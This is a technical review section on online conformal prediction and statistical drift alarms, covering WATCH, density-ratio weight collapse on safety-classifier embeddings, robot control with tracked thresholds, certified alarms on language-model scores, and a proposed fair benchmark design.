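*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of parallel tests by applying several learned martingales to different feature spaces to help narrow down where a problem lies.

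#### Gaps between the theory and the implementation

Earlier versions of *WATCH* overstated the range of conditions under which weighted p-values are independent. The corrected theorem also requires that each new observation depend on past values but not on their order. This condition holds under the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests.

A second gap is that, once the correction starts, WATCH's implementation compares every new score with the same fixed calibration set. The p-values therefore share that set's random errors and may not be independent. In that case, the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the calibration set is large enough to match the true score distribution, or if each test uses a fresh set.

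An alarm can also come from a poor estimate of the density ratio, even when the shift is not too extreme to correct. In one simulation, a straight boundary could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. With logistic regression as the classifier, the intervals became too wide and the weighted test fired. With a small neural network, the same shift caused no alarm.

### When density-ratio weights collapse

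Neural networks represent text as embeddings, lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and density ratios are hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried to reweight the calibration scores of four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The weights were useless for three of the four classifiers under every type of shift tested.

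Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish calibration prompts from later ones by their embeddings, which had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. In the three failures, it separated the two sets perfectly, so the ratio for every calibration prompt fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong had set to keep the weights stable. All 300 calibration scores were then weighted equally, as they had been before, so the method could not adapt.

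The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, does not detect this failure. It is (sum of the weights)² divided by the sum of squared weights, and it is low when a few scores carry most of the weight. Here the weights were equal, so it was 300 out of 300, its best possible value. In WATCH, equal weights would reduce the weighted test to an ordinary martingale, so even a harmless covariate shift could set off the alarm.

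Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis partly solved the problem. On a collection of real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 64 dimensions the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and at 128 dimensions the weights for both classifiers did. Leong did not measure whether compression restores coverage under the other types of shift. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the label mix changed together with the inputs. The gain in coverage therefore does not show that the weights corrected a pure covariate shift.

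The classifier can easily find a difference between old and new prompts when no shift exists. As a control, Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into "old" and "new" for one of the three affected models. The logistic regression classified 94% of its training prompts correctly but did no better than chance on unseen prompts, and 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum. An operator can run the same check on data from a stable period before relying on the weights for a diagnosis.

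## Experiments that compare adaptation with alarms

Papers on online conformal methods usually report coverage and the width of prediction sets, but rarely how soon the adapted level or the score threshold would have signaled a change, or how often it would have given a false alarm. The simulations in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, for example, report coverage, interval width and step sizes, but no alarm times. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* includes a detector, but it uses a quantile that stays fixed within each round.

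Atarmla comes closest to testing the trajectory itself. Its limits on excess misses over 800 steps were in effect limits on how far the tracked threshold had moved, because the two are proportional. However, the scores were simulated, and there were no false alarms in only 40 drift-free runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per run.

### A robot that responds to its threshold

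In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a tracked threshold as a sign of distribution shift and let it change a robot's behaviour. In their driving simulation, a car shares four lanes with 50 others, and each run ends at a collision or after 40 seconds. A neural network forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (contact). Quantile tracking adjusts the threshold q_t for these forecasts, with a 90% coverage target and a learning rate of 0.1 times an estimate of the largest score.

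At each step, the switching rule adds q_t to the forecast to get the upper end of the prediction interval. If the sum reaches a chosen limit, a cautious policy drives the car; otherwise, a fast policy does. The policies and the forecasting network were trained at speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, so tests at higher speeds were outside their training range. The table shows the average number of seconds before a run ended.

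| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Learned policy with the forecast as an input | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Learned policy with the forecast and q_t as inputs | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switching rule | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

Slower driving probably explains part of the switching rule's advantage. In the 20–40 range, the car averaged 23.9 metres per second with the switching rule and 35.1 with the fast policy. A better comparison varied the switching limit and either replaced q_t with other measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement among five networks, or removed it. At the same collision frequency, the car drove faster with q_t than with any of the five alternatives.

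The policy that had to learn how to use q_t as an input did much worse than the simple rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that it encountered only small thresholds during training and so never learned how to act when the threshold was large.

The experiment shows that q_t can improve a decision, but the paper reports no detection delays or false-alarm rates, so the experiment does not show how well q_t detects a shift. The rule can also switch without a shift, because a vehicle close ahead raises the forecast.

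The car's response also changes the evidence of drift. The coverage guarantee assumes that driving cautiously for long enough brings the miss rate below its target. The threshold then falls and the car speeds up again, even if the conditions that caused the errors persist. The time spent above the limit therefore may not match how long the shift lasts.

The team also tested the rule on a four-legged robot, using a network that forecast whether the camera would lose track of the robot's position two steps later. When the forecast plus q_t reached 0.8, the rule reduced the controller's gain by 20% per step, which slowed the robot. Below 0.8, it raised the gain by 10% per step. The robot walked three closed paths, three times each under familiar and unfamiliar gains. With this rule, it generally finished closer to its starting point than with a rule that used only the forecast, but it usually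 took slightly longer.

The network gave many false warnings, so the team added an exception that sped the robot up when the forecast minus q_t was below 0.2 and the forecast plus q_t was above 1.1. Both can be true only if q_t is above 0.45, so some of the largest thresholds made the robot faster. A high q_t shows that the forecasts are poor, but not whether they predict too many failures or too few.

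Some later robotics work uses similar signals. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, for example, the robot requests more feedback from its expert. Newer drift detectors such as WATCH and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* do not rely on an adapted threshold.

### Adaptation and a certified alarm on identical scores

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Prasanjit Dubey and Xiaoming Huo ran online conformal prediction and an alarm on the same scores from the language model Qwen2.5. The model scored the ten answer options for each multiple-choice question, using documents from eight separate collections.

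The alarm works like the residual test, but it uses misses at a frozen threshold and replaces α_t with the certified allowance for that threshold's miss rate. It fires when the bettor's capital reaches 40. The probability of this is at most 2.5% if the allowance is correct, and another 2.5% covers the chance that it is wrong.

With an allowance of 0.175, for example, a bettor who knew that the miss rate had risen to 48.6% could reach 40 in about 15 questions on average. (This figure and the estimates below that are not in the published results are original calculations.) The real bettor is slower because it has to learn the stake from past outcomes.

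In the main experiment, each run switched to a single subject after 500 questions. An independent audit classified a shift as harmful if the miss rate exceeded the allowance. Within 5,000 questions, the alarm fired in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 192 runs with a benign shift or the 30 with no shift. It also did not fire in 18 runs from three combinations of subject and calibration split that the audit could not classify.

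This clean separation is strong evidence that the alarm measures what its designers intended. However, the audit and the alarm both compare misses with the allowance, so the result does not extend to every kind of drift. The runs also repeated a limited number of shifts. If every combination had six runs, which was the average for the three unclassified combinations, the 210 harmful runs represent 35 different shifts.

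The direct comparison with online conformal prediction gave the following averages after the change.

| Questions after the change | Misses, online | Options per set, online | Misses, frozen threshold | Options per set, frozen threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 10.1% | 8.84 | 12.6% | 8.63 | silent |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 8.54 | 23.6% | 7.71 | fired |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 8.89 | 48.6% | 5.65 | fired |

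After the change to philosophy, the size of the online answer sets stayed almost as steady as their miss rate, but the threshold must have moved. On philosophy questions, an average of only 5.65 options had scores below the frozen threshold, so the online method needed a higher one to include 8.89.

The comparison does not test that movement as an alarm, and it reports neither the step size nor the path of the online threshold. If these runs also had 4,500 questions after the change, the online miss rates correspond to roughly 31 excess misses for philosophy, 9 for computer science and 5 for no shift. With a constant step size, the threshold would have risen in proportion to these counts. A limit on the threshold might therefore have detected the philosophy shift easily, but it might not have distinguished the computer science shift from chance, even though that shift nearly doubled the frozen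 threshold's miss rate.

An earlier experiment with the smaller model GPT-2 gave similar but less stable results. In one set of runs, the online miss rates on two collections of questions were 11.8% and 12.1%, while the alarm fired in 27% of runs on the first collection and in all runs on the second. In a separate set of 15 runs on the second collection, the alarm fired only five times.

### The published trajectories

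Gibbs and Candès published charts of α_t for their 2021 experiments on stock volatility and election night. Both experiments used a target miscoverage of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so the limits from the drift-free example are a rough guide for reading the charts.

Across the four stocks, the adapted miscoverage level ranged from about 0.05 to about 0.15. That range is equivalent to 20 misses, or 4% of a 500-day window, which explains why coverage over two years stayed close to 90%.

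A lower limit of 0.055 would have flagged at most the deepest dips. A limit of 0.07 would have flagged more, but with ideal calibration it gives a false alarm about every 2,300 steps, or roughly two in each record of 4,000 to 5,000 trading days. The 1,250-day calibration window also makes the level return towards 0.1 after a lasting change, so the charts understate how far the market had moved from its earlier state.

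These charts cannot be used to measure detection delay, because the true times of the market changes are unknown. They also cannot be used to estimate a fair false-alarm rate, because Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks after a constant level had failed on them. For the eight other stocks and indices, they published coverage but no trajectories.

The level fell further on election night, from 0.1 to about 0.03 or lower, so an alarm with a limit of 0.055 would have fired. This drop corresponds to at least 14 excess misses. Gibbs and Candès made the first prediction after 500 counties. Before each later prediction, they refitted the model on a random three quarters of the counties seen so far and calibrated it on the rest. New counties therefore entered the calibration set gradually, while old ones remained.

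The election data could be used to measure detection delay, because Gibbs and Candès ordered the counties by time zone and the boundaries between zones are known. Their paper reports coverage around these boundaries but no alarm times. Repeated random orderings of all counties would provide drift-free runs for comparison.

### Whether the level learns or only reacts

A fall in α_t can reflect a real need for wider sets or just a chance run of misses. Osbert Bastani and colleagues objected that adaptive conformal inference might achieve good coverage without learning the required level α*. Instead, α_t might swing above and below α*, with overly wide sets making up for overly narrow ones.

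Gibbs and Candès answered this objection in their later paper on DtACI. They grouped stock predictions by level and found that coverage stayed close to 90% in most groups, with similar results for both versions of the nonconformity score.

This check uses the same idea as the residual test, which bets on err_t − α_t. If 10% of outcomes miss at level 0.05, misses are twice as frequent as the level implies, so the low level reflects more than chance. However, the evidence is for DtACI's average of several levels, so it doesn't apply directly to a level with a constant step size.

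Sets may need to be wider even without drift. Volatile trading days come in clusters, and the model may not predict all of that clustering. The adapted level would then fall during turbulent periods even if the process never changed. The check can therefore rule out purely accidental dips but not false alarms from serial dependence.

Simulations allow a more direct check because α* is known. In the simulation with a jumping Gaussian mean, large jumps moved α* for the one-sided prediction sets between about 0.59 and 0.003, and DtACI's level followed these changes well. Small jumps moved α* only between about 0.114 and 0.087.

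The published curves are averages over 100 trials, smoothed over 50 steps, but an operator has only one run. At γ = 0.005, the level in a single run fluctuates by chance with a standard deviation of 0.015, which is larger than the smaller movements of α* around 0.1. An average curve can therefore show a change that would be invisible in any single run.

Bastani and colleagues proposed multivalid conformal prediction, which aims for correct coverage at every value of its level. In these simulations its level hardly followed α* when the data changed, and on the stocks it was often almost constant. An alarm on such a level would have little to detect, whatever the method's long-run coverage.

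### How to test the trajectory fairly

A direct test should compute the nonconformity scores once and replay them through every alarm. It should compare alarms that fire when α_t or q_t crosses a limit, the residual test, and alarms on misses at a frozen threshold. Including a conformal CUSUM would show how much evidence an alarm loses by using only misses. An alarm on the online method's recent miss rate would serve as a control, since adaptation should make that alarm insensitive to lasting changes.

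All the alarms need the same average run length, or differences in delay may only reflect stricter limits for some alarms. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) calibrates its detectors in this way. For each detector, it reports the average delay in runs without an earlier false alarm, and the shares of runs with an alarm before the change, with a correct alarm within 1,000 observations of the change, and with no alarm in that time.

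The runs used to set the limits should be separate from the test runs and continue until an alarm. If run lengths are roughly exponential, 1,000 drift-free runs are enough to estimate the average run length to within about 3%. A limit chosen for a shorter period can be misleading. In synthetic tests by Dubey and Huo, classical detectors with limits set for 5,000 observations gave false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs by observation 20,000.

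Their synthetic scores also cover a range of harmful shifts. The scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the shift, and the frozen threshold is 0.9. Each run has 5,000 observations, and the shift comes after the first 2,000. The table adds the required level for each shift and shows how often three alarms detected it.

| Miss rate at the frozen threshold | Required level α* | Betting on misses | Conformal martingale on scores | CUSUM that knows the new miss rate |
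|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 0.081 | 60.3% | 34.3% | 91.7% |
| 14.6% | 0.068 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| 19.0% | 0.051 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| 27.1% | 0.035 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 41.0% | 0.021 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.7% |

At γ = 0.005, the average level would fall below a limit of 0.055 only for the three largest shifts. For the two smaller shifts, the level would cross the limit only by chance, so the comparison would be most informative for them. Each step size needs its own limit, and step sizes such as 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 would cover the range from slow to fast adaptation.

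The test should run every setting with a fixed calibration set and with rolling windows of, for example, 250 and 1,250 scores. Changes should last longer than the longest window and begin at random times, when the level may be above or below its target. For rolling windows, the results should show whether the alarm fires before new scores have replaced the old ones.

Experiments should include at least two kinds of benign shift. In one kind, the scores change but the misses at the frozen threshold stay the same. With three such changes, Dubey and Huo's alarm on misses fired in 0.3% of runs, while the conformal martingale fired in 14%, 96% and 97%. An alarm on the adapted level with a fixed calibration set should also rarely fire, because the cut-off for 90% coverage does not change.

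In the other form, cases become easier, as when younger patients are added to the medical data in WATCH's experiment. The adapted level then rises and can cross an upper limit. This is a false alarm only if the operator doesn't want to know when prediction sets have become too wide, so whoever designs the test must decide this in advance.

The experiments should start with simulated independent scores, to check the delays calculated for the worked example. They should then use real streams, with alarm limits set from long stable periods, because serial dependence could change both the delays and the ranking of the alarms.
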